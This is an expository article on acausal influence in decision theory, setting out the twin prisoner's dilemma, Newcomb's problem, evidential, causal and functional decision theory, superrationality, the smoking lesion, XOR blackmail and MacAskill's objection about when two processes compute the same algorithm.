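# Acausal influence in decision theory: choosing as if for every instance of one's algorithm

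## Choosing when a copy or a predictor runs the same procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most of its problems, a choice matters only through its effects, so the agent compares what each available act would cause and picks the best. This approach is harder to apply in a few problems where the agent's decision procedure also runs somewhere else, such as in a copy of the agent or in the model a predictor uses to forecast the choice. The agent cannot affect that other process, but both will return the same result, so some philosophers hold that the agent should choose as if it were settling both. "Acausal influence" is a name for the bearing that such a choice would have on events it does not cause. Whether it exists is disputed, and the debate centers on two thought experiments, the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

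### The twin prisoner's dilemma

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to both standard theories, gives a convenient version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her perfect psychological twin must each cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way and weigh the same considerations. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, so neither choice affects the other. The payoffs are in dollars, which stand for how much each of them values the result for herself.

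| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The argument for defecting is that it dominates cooperating. One act dominates another if, holding the rest of the world constant, it sometimes does better and never does worse. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the twin defects, she gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Nothing she does in her own room changes which case she is in, and in both cases she gains $1,000 by defecting.

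The argument for cooperating is that the twins reason alike, so they will make the same choice. This rules out the two cells of the table in which their choices differ. The remaining outcomes are a million each if both cooperate and a thousand each if both defect, and a million is better.

Both sides accept the same facts. A defector who relies on dominance knows that her twin is relying on it too, and expects to leave with $1,000. The two sides disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines choosing otherwise, and the standard theories make that disagreement precise.

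### Two ways of computing expected utility

Under both theories, the agent maximises expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by a probability and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability she uses.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome conditional on the act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its usual form in 1965, and Armendt writes Jeffrey's formula as

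V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) · V(A & Cᵢ)

The Cᵢ are the possible consequences of act A, and P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's degree of belief in Cᵢ given that she does A. An act scores well if learning that she had done it would be good news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the agent were to act in a certain way. As Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, explains, Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed in 1978 to calculate

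U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · D(Sᵢ)

where A □→ Sᵢ means "if I were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain" and D(Sᵢ) is the desirability of Sᵢ. Causal decision theorists read these counterfactuals so that they track what the act brings about. If an act has no influence on some state of the world, that state keeps the same probability whichever act the agent considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the contrast compactly: outcomes have probabilities that depend on the act, and CDT takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

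In the twin case, let p be the agent's probability that her twin cooperates. Her own act does not affect the twin, so a causal decision theorist uses the same p in both calculations:

U(cooperate) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

U(defect) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Defecting comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, which restates the dominance argument in arithmetic. An evidential decision theorist instead uses the probability that the twin cooperates conditional on each act. For a perfect twin, this probability is 1 given that the agent cooperates and 0 given that she defects. So V(cooperate) = $1,000,000 and V(defect) = $1,000, and the agent cooperates.

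### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the other case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has now left.

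Let p this time be the probability that box B is full. The agent's act cannot alter what is already in the box, so the causal calculation has the same shape as before:

U(one-box) = $1,000,000p

U(two-box) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

The evidential calculation uses the predictor's record:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

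A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and an evidential decision theorist takes one. However, an agent who is certain that she will two-box cannot use the evidential formula to evaluate one-boxing, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero.

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974), Gardner printed a text in which Nozick returned to the puzzle. Many of the magazine's readers had tried to counter the dominance argument by dividing up the possibilities differently. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates. The readers suggested that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and "box B is full"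 is not independent of them.

Nozick had considered that rule but gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. The gene also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the man's career has no effect on who his father was. Nozick concludes that an agent may ignore dominance only if her acts influence the states, not if they merely change how likely she thinks the states are.

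This is a serious objection to using conditional probabilities as a general guide to action, but it does less to settle Newcomb's problem. Nozick noted that an easy case can't force a verdict in a similar but harder one, because whatever makes the second case harder may also be a reason to decide it differently. One possible difference here is that the predictor, or something the predictor has built, may work through the chooser's reasons and reach the same conclusion, while the gene only predisposes the man to a career.

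One-boxers tend to leave with a million dollars, and two-boxers with only a thousand. David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* describes how each side sees this. One-boxers think they are choosing between the million and the thousand. Two-boxers, including Lewis, think the million is already either there or not, and that their choice doesn't affect whether they get it. On this view, a rich one-boxer had a full box in front of her and passed up another $1,000.

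Opinion remains divided. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 took one box and 37 took two, and most of the others thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean the other way. Of the 1,071 who answered the question in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% favoured one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among non-philosophers, answers depend on how the problem is worded. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports one study with a one-boxing majority and another with a two-boxing majority, and suggests that the second did more to control for belief in backwards causation. If that is right, some non-philosophers take one box because they think their choice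 causes the box to have been filled, which is not what defenders of acausal influence have in mind.

### Lewis's argument that the two cases are one

The arithmetic looks the same for the twins and the boxes because, according to Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the problems are the same. He restates the prisoner's dilemma so that each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he gets the million.

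Newcomb's problem differs only in the last condition, which makes the million depend on a prediction that the agent will not take his thousand. Lewis argues in stages that this difference is inessential. The prediction can come at any time, provided the agent cannot affect it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that could be used to make one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of his predicament and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica of a person in a predicament is another person in the same predicament, which for a prisoner is the fellow prisoner.

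A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica, but Lewis calculates that a replica only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough for the two theories to recommend different choices. If the replica matches the agent's choice with probability q, then leaving the thousand has an evidential value of q × $1,000,000, and taking it has a value of (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it has the higher value when q exceeds 0.5005. Below that figure, both theories recommend taking the thousand.

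The argument shows that a verdict on Newcomb's problem commits its holder to the corresponding verdict on the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers probably find the million should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis held that it is rational to defect however alike the partners are, even if they are certain that they will decide alike. The identity of the two problems doesn't settle which position is right. But prisoner's dilemmas are, as Lewis remarks, deplorably common, so the subject can't be ignored just because predictors with sealed boxes are fanciful.

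### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter's June 1983 column, later collected in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), is an early and unusually frank statement of the idea of choosing for everybody. Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If the moves differed, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95.

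Hofstadter argues that valid reasoning compels everyone who follows it. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39 without needing to communicate. Likewise, if reason alone settles the question in the letter, all twenty players will reach the same answer, so they will all choose C or all choose D. Each player prefers the $57 from all Cs to the $19 from all Ds, so Hofstadter concludes that each should cooperate. He calls players superrational when they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end.

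He answers the objection that this is a belief in magic with the example of a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division. Someone who was about to write 49 notices the mistake and corrects it to 39. The correction changes that person's belief about what the others wrote without changing the papers in the envelopes.

The reply answers the charge of magic, but if a change of mind alters only what a player expects to find in the envelopes, a causal decision theorist will ask why that expectation should guide the choice. The premise that all rational players reach the same answer does not help, because it holds just as well if the answer is D. Lewis could accept it and conclude that twenty rational players will all defect and collect $19 each. The dispute is entirely over a further step that Hofstadter needs, in which the player ranks the outcomes where everyone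 chooses alike and lets that ranking determine the answer.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. One defector explained that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the other moves as fixed. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. The experiment is a weak test of superrationality, because players with such different reasons do not meet Hofstadter's condition. It does suggest that the condition is hard to meet, even among clever people who have read the same letter.

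Players who all follow the same rule can still act differently if the rule involves chance. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a billion dollars goes to the sender if exactly one of them does. If they all send or all refrain, nobody wins. The best shared rule is that each player rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if one particular face comes up. This produces exactly one telegram about 38% of the time and gives each player a little under a 2% chance of the money. In the two-player dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, randomising brings no gain. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

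### One algorithm, several instances

The examples of the schoolchildren and the dice both require distinguishing a procedure from the occasions on which something carries it out. A decision algorithm is the procedure that takes an agent's information and options and returns a choice. An instance is one physical or simulated process that carries out that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The machines may differ in design, but if they work properly, both will display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Both compute the same sum, though neither acts on the other. Likewise, the twin prisoner's dilemma has one decision algorithm with an instance in each room.

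Newcomb's predictor is a less obvious case than a copy, since it faces no boxes and may be nothing like the agent. It belongs with copies because of how it arrives at an accurate prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and reads the prediction off it. If the representation starts from the agent's information and options and follows her reasoning to a conclusion, it goes through the same steps as her later deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the predictor does not literally implement the agent's decision function but contains an accurate representation of it, so that the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. Lewis had already allowed that a replica might consist of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper.

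The argument covers only predictors who reproduce the agent's reasoning. Someone who forecast the choice from the agent's age and home town might have a good record without reproducing any of her thinking, and would be much more like Nozick's gene than like a twin. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor works. Two readers who agree on every principle of choice may therefore disagree about which boxes to take, because one pictures a simulation and the other a table of statistics.

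Suppose the agent knows that the other process is an instance of the same algorithm. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, meaning that he makes certain it happens without truly causing it. If he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a suitable stone here. Lewis was willing to grant complete certainty that two prisoners would decide alike, but he saw in it no reason to cooperate. Leslie and Lewis agree about what the other instance will do, but disagree about whether an instance's decision settles only the movement of one body or the answer that the algorithm gives wherever it runs.

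## What links one instance to another

If a decision settles the answer that an algorithm gives wherever it runs, something must link the instances. Defenders of acausal influence look for a relation that is weaker than causation but still bears on what an agent should do. The link cannot be one instance causing another, because neither twin affects the other. Correlation is not enough either, because the correlation between scholarship and early death gives the man in Nozick's story no reason to choose baseball.

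### Four relations between events

Causation is the easiest relation to recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. If the calculator displayed a different number, she would write that instead.

A correlation between two things does not by itself mean that changing one would change the other. Suppose a calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If you know that the colours match, you can infer one from the other. But if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

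Two events can also be correlated because they have a common cause. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) gives the example of a die roll written on two slips of paper, one sent to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. Neither sum affects the other, but a sum of 10 in Mongolia means that both slips show at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5.

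Finally, two processes may compute the same function. Yudkowsky replaces the envelopes with two calculators, one in each place, both set to multiply 678 by 987. They will display the same number even though no signal passes between them.

The link between the calculators differs from an ordinary common cause, even if one factory made them both. The difference appears when an observer learns everything about how each process starts. Once she has read the number on the slip, she learns nothing more about the sum on Neptune from seeing the sum in Mongolia. Statisticians say that the common cause "screens off" each effect from the other. Now suppose that she inspects both calculators transistor by transistor and confirms what they will multiply, but does not work out the product. A reliable informant tells her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each number a probability of one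 half on each screen. If her inspection had screened off one display from the other, she would give a probability of one quarter to the Mongolian calculator showing 669,186 while the Neptunian one shows 669,168. In fact she gives this almost no probability. Yudkowsky remarks that she would not pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if it happens.

The factory cannot account for the remaining correlation between the displays, because the observer has already examined everything the factory contributed. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of the computation and links it to both displays. The variable represents the observer's uncertainty about arithmetic, so someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need it. He does not mean that the product of two numbers acts on the screens.

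So far, this concerns only what an observer should believe. If the agent treats the result of a computation as what she is choosing, it also becomes advice about what to do.

### Subjunctive dependence and the rule of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. The term comes from the subjunctive mood of the claim that if the function returned something else, both systems would output something else. How alike two processes must be to compute the same function is a separate question. Wei Dai's earlier proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, allows for looser logical links, such as when one program returns only the first bit of another's output.

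On this definition, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. What the scribe writes depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. The matching pink cases don't depend on each other in either way. The instances don't need a shared history, since humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree. Timing doesn't matter either. Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a prediction can depend on a choice in this sense even if the predictor made it before the agent was born.

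Functional decision theory (FDT) puts this relation where CDT puts causation. To state the rule exactly, its authors borrow a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The expression do(X = x) is an instruction to set X to the value x, recompute everything downstream of X, and leave the rest of the graph alone. Soares and Levinstein write CDT's rule as

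U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)

where s ranges over the possible states of the world and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. FDT's rule is

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Here FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision algorithm when its inputs are her probabilities P and her graph G. The two formulas differ only in the variable the agent sets. A CDT agent supposes that she performs a certain act, while an FDT agent supposes that her algorithm returns that act, and her own movement is then one of several effects of that output. An EDT agent sets no variable and uses the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a).

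An FDT agent's graph needs arrows for logical dependence as well as causation, and FDT's rule does not supply them. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and they suggest that this may be the largest open problem for FDT. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on how someone draws the graph, and an agent who left out the arrow to her twin could apply the rule perfectly and still defect. A separate difficulty is that the rule requires an agent to suppose that a fixed function returned something it does not return.

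### The twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem as graphs

For the twin prisoner's dilemma, the FDT agent draws two paths from one starting point:

algorithm's output → agent's act → payoffs

algorithm's output → twin's act → payoffs

She first sets the output to "cooperate". Both her act and her twin's depend on that output, so she recomputes both. They both cooperate, and she receives $1,000,000. When she sets the output to "defect", they both defect, and she receives $1,000. She therefore cooperates. She never considers an outcome in which the twins act differently, because no setting of the output produces one.

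A CDT agent may be just as sure that the twins will match, but she evaluates each option by setting the node for her own act in a causal graph. No arrow runs from that node to the twin's act, so the probability of the twin's act stays the same whichever option she supposes, and defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction takes the place of the twin's act:

algorithm's output → agent's act → payoff

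algorithm's output → prediction → contents of box B → payoff

If the agent sets the output to "one box", she takes one box, and box B is full with probability 0.99. If she sets it to "two boxes", the probability is 0.01. Her expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for an EDT agent, who treats her own act as evidence of what is in the box. The two methods can give different answers when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the algorithm's output, or when the agent has already seen what is in the box.

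Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent should leave the other $1,000 even once her reasoning has made her almost certain that she will take one box, and 99% sure that the million is there. Her confidence in the full box rests on her algorithm returning "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that it returns "two boxes", and then the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left box B empty. She refuses to hold the prediction fixed when she imagines a different choice, but she does not believe that anything travels back in time.

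Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of imagining the impossible case in which the agent's hand does one thing while her decision function returns another. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine this. He says that when they consider the agent taking one box, they suppose that her decision function returns "one box" too, but hold the content of the box fixed. If Schwarz is right, both sides let the output vary with the act and disagree only about the arrow from the output to the prediction. The calculators show why an observer would want that arrow in her graph, but a causal decision theorist can grant this and still deny that an agent should use the arrow to compare her options.

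### What Drescher, Yudkowsky and Spohn put upstream

FDT has several forerunners, which differ in what they take the prediction to depend on. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) argues that a choice can be a means to something it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares credit him with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. This prediction depends on the algorithm's output for one particular input, the sight of both boxes full.

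In this version, CDT and EDT agents who see the million also take the $1,000, because they already know what box B contains. A good predictor foresees this and almost always leaves box B empty for them. An FDT agent supposes that her algorithm gives a particular output for the input "box full" and works out what would follow, including what she would be likely to see. If she would take both boxes on finding B empty, the expected value is $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when B is full and $11,000 for taking it, so she leaves it even though she can see the million. Someone who accepts FDT's graph for the original problem must therefore either accept this much stranger recommendation or explain why the agent may now rely on what she sees.

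In timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, the prediction depends on the abstract computation that the agent carries out. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the rule as choosing as though "controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m. and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. They fill box B if the copy takes only that box, and at 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. Andy's state at 7 a.m. is a common cause of both choices, but the graph needs more than that, because someone could examine that state completely, not know what Andy will do, and still expect the two choices to match. As with the calculators, Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the computation, with arrows to the copy's choice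 and to Andy's.

Yudkowsky also argues that causal decision theorists are inconsistent. Bob, who accepts CDT, watches a thousand games. Whenever another player takes only box B, Bob expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which the player's act has no bearing on the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case. Bob can answer that his beliefs haven't changed, since he would also expect the million if he saw himself on film taking only box B. He uses a different graph because he is now comparing options, and setting his own act cuts it off from its causes. The argument is effective against someone who thinks that choosing and predicting call for the same graph, but CDT is based on the view that they don't.

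Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to reach one-boxing with ordinary causes alone. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. His change of mind came from distinguishing an act from the decision situation behind it, meaning the agent's beliefs and desires as they issue in an intention. That situation causes the act, and Spohn suggests that it causes the prediction as well:

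decision situation → act

decision situation → prediction → contents of box B

In Spohn's account, the decision situation causes both the act and the prediction, and both paths run forwards in time. An agent who decides on one box thereby causes the predictor to expect it, so causal decision theory itself recommends one-boxing. Leaving the decision situation out of the graph makes an arrow seem to run backwards from the act to the prediction, which Spohn treats as the trace of their common cause.

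The proposal works best in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, forms the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and anyone who has it is paid whether or not they later drink. Someone who decides before midnight to drink the toxin and not to reconsider causes both the favourable scan and the drinking.

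In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has left, which seems too late for her decision to cause the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along and discover this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and the weakness is substantial, because deliberation that uncovers an existing commitment looks more like evidence about what is in the box than a cause of it. His approach also needs a causal route from the decision to the prediction, and there is none between strangers on opposite sides of the universe who happen to reason alike. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but it does so by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph, which is closer to Yudkowsky's approach.

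### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

If subjunctive dependence differs from correlation, there should be cases where an agent guided by one would act differently from an agent guided by the other. The traditional example is the smoking lesion, which has the same structure as Nozick's story about the scholar. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer. The agent does not know whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

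If she treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and refraining as a sure sign of its absence, the evidential calculation gives the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. An EDT agent therefore refrains, although refraining does nothing for her health. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent. The lesion does not model the FDT agent's reasoning, so her graph has an arrow from the algorithm's output to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer. Her probability of cancer is therefore the same whichever act the algorithm outputs, and smoking adds something she values. FDT thus recommends taking one box and smoking, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends on these figures.

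To defend both taking one box and smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she would bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because this would not change whether she has the lesion. The comparison reveals a difference between predictors and lesions, but it concerns a commitment that causes the prediction. A CDT agent can therefore agree with all of it and still take both boxes if she has made no commitment and the predictor has left.

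Defenders of EDT deny that their theory forbids smoking. Their main reply is the tickle defence, which Yudkowsky attributes to the philosopher Ellery Eells. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. An agent who notices this desire, the "tickle", already has the bad news, and acting on it tells her nothing more about her arteries. Let c be her probability of dying of cancer given that she has the desire. Then

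V(smoke) = (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

V(refrain) = (1 − c) × $1,000,000

and an EDT agent smokes. The desire screens off the act from the cancer, just as the number on the slip screened off one sum from the other.

The defence works only if the agent can observe what moves her to act, and if the lesion affects her choice only through what she observes. Eells extended it to agents with poor insight into their own motives. Such an agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats this until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that the process may never end.

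Most people who want a cigarette know that they do, so requiring an agent to know her own desires is not demanding, and without that condition the smoking lesion is a peculiar case. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires. They add that the correlation would disappear in a population of evidential decision theory (EDT) agents who avoided smoking, and they advise philosophers to abandon the example. Schwarz agrees with the EDT defenders Arif Ahmed and Huw Price that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual. Timeless decision theory depends on self-knowledge in a similar way. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent who wants to smoke takes that desire as given, and it is already evidence about the gene, while the theory as formulated does not cover an agent who cannot observe her own utility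 function.

The tickle defence may also change EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. Spohn sets out the graph behind Eells's argument, in which some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision situation. If the agent knows her decision situation, that knowledge screens off her act from the prediction, and she should take both boxes. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Abram Demski says the answer depends on how much the predictor knows. If it can predict her choice no better than she can, her self-knowledge screens off the prediction, and an EDT agent learns to take both boxes. If it knows her choice better than she does, the correlation survives and she takes one box. The calculator example suggests how the correlation could survive. An agent may know all her desires and beliefs and still not have worked out what they will lead her to do, while a simulation of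 her has already finished.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Levinstein prefer a test to which the tickle defence does not apply. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity is infallible, finds out whether the rumour is true and what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. ("XOR" is logicians' shorthand for "exactly one of the two".) She receives the letter, which explains all this.

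| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent conditions on having received the letter, so she compares the two cases in which it is sent. If she pays, the house is free of termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. Among people who receive the letter, paying correlates perfectly with having a sound house, but only because the predictor writes to some people and not to others. Among everyone the predictor considers, people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse.

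A CDT agent refuses, because $1,000 sent to a blackmailer does not remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but she imagines the alternative differently. Her algorithm's output has arrows to her act and to the sending of the letter, and none to the termites, so she compares the rows of the table. If p is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, her expected losses are

Pay: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

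Refuse: p × $1,000,000

Refusing saves her (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. The predictor's behaviour does depend on her algorithm in this case, but through that dependence she can determine only when the letter comes, and its arrival doesn't benefit her. Asked what would have happened had she paid, a CDT agent with termites would say she would have lost another $1,000, while an FDT agent would say the letter would never have come.

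Self-knowledge doesn't help the EDT agent in XOR blackmail, because no hidden desire produces the correlation. She pays even if she understands her motives perfectly and already expects to pay. This makes XOR blackmail a stronger objection to EDT than the smoking lesion.

However, the objection applies to an EDT agent who first conditions on the letter and then ranks her acts. If she instead chose a policy before any letter arrived, her choice would give her no evidence about the termites. She would compare the same two rows as the FDT agent and refuse. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant cites XOR blackmail as a case that easily separates EDT from CDT when agents update on what they observe. He thinks the two theories are hard to separate when agents do not update, unless their beliefs depart from ordinary probability theory. An evidential decision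 theorist can therefore refuse to pay without adopting subjunctive dependence, if she is willing to choose as though she had not yet read the letter.

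## When two processes count as the same algorithm

An FDT agent's graph has arrows from her algorithm's output to every process that computes the same function, so she has to know which processes those are. An exact copy of her in an identical room clearly qualifies. Outside thought experiments, the other process may run on different hardware, take different steps or start from different information, and she has to know which of these differences mean it no longer computes the same function.

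Two processes can differ in many ways and still count as the same algorithm. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that defecting against a replica would not become rational just because the replica had different hair, height or tastes in food. Only its way of deciding about prisoner's dilemmas matters. The essay adds that any two rational players are replicas in this respect, but that goes too far, since Lewis and Hofstadter both reasoned carefully about the dilemma and came to opposite conclusions.

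Requiring identical program text would be too strict. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 essay, describes Moshe Tennenholtz's model of players who submit programs that can read each other's code. At first, programs in that model cooperated only if they were identical, so a trivial rewording could end cooperation. Later researchers built programs that cooperate with partners whose code differs. Two sorting programs can also use different methods but always return the same list. A contributor to *I want to review FDT: are my criticisms legitimate?* argues that a decision theory should recognise when two different algorithms are functionally equivalent in this way.

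Two processes count as the same algorithm only if they agree over a range of problems, not just one, including some with different answers. A card with "cooperate" printed on it matches a cooperating agent, but the card would read the same if she defected.

### MacAskill's calculators

All of this assumes that a physical process computes one function rather than another. The philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is any fact about which function it computes until someone interprets the inputs and outputs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it prints a minus sign where the ordinary one prints none, and vice versa. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

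If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different function. If people there write the sign in front of positive numbers, the two machines compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill holds that there are only two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm. If so, there is also no deeper fact about whether Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's algorithm, even when she simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation's output is read in a way that makes the algorithms the same, and two boxes if it is read in a way that makes them different.

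A theory of physical computation might settle when two processes count as the same algorithm, but MacAskill doubts that existing theories can. Under most of them, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states, and such mappings are plentiful. If some part of the US economy happened to map onto the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and the change in the economy could outweigh the value of whatever she was choosing between.

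The objection has two parts, and the part about notation is easier to answer. *Pragmatic FDT* replies that the calculators are isomorphic, which means that one function becomes the other under a consistent relabelling. Functions f and g are isomorphic if there is an invertible relabelling i of the inputs and another, o, of the outputs such that

g(i(x)) = o(f(x))

for every input x. For the calculators, i leaves the sum as it is and o reverses the sign. Anyone who knows this can work out either display from the other, whatever the minus sign means in either country. A reader who replied to MacAskill applied the point to a simulation that prints its answers in French. The agent should compare "one box" paired with "une boîte" against "two boxes" paired with "deux boîtes". The money in box B depends on which words the simulation prints, and reinterpreting the words does not move the money.

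This reply shows that FDT needs only a known rule for getting from one process's output to the other's, so the two processes don't have to be the same in any deep sense. A contrarian twin who always did the opposite of the agent would also satisfy the equation, and the agent would be right to take that into account.

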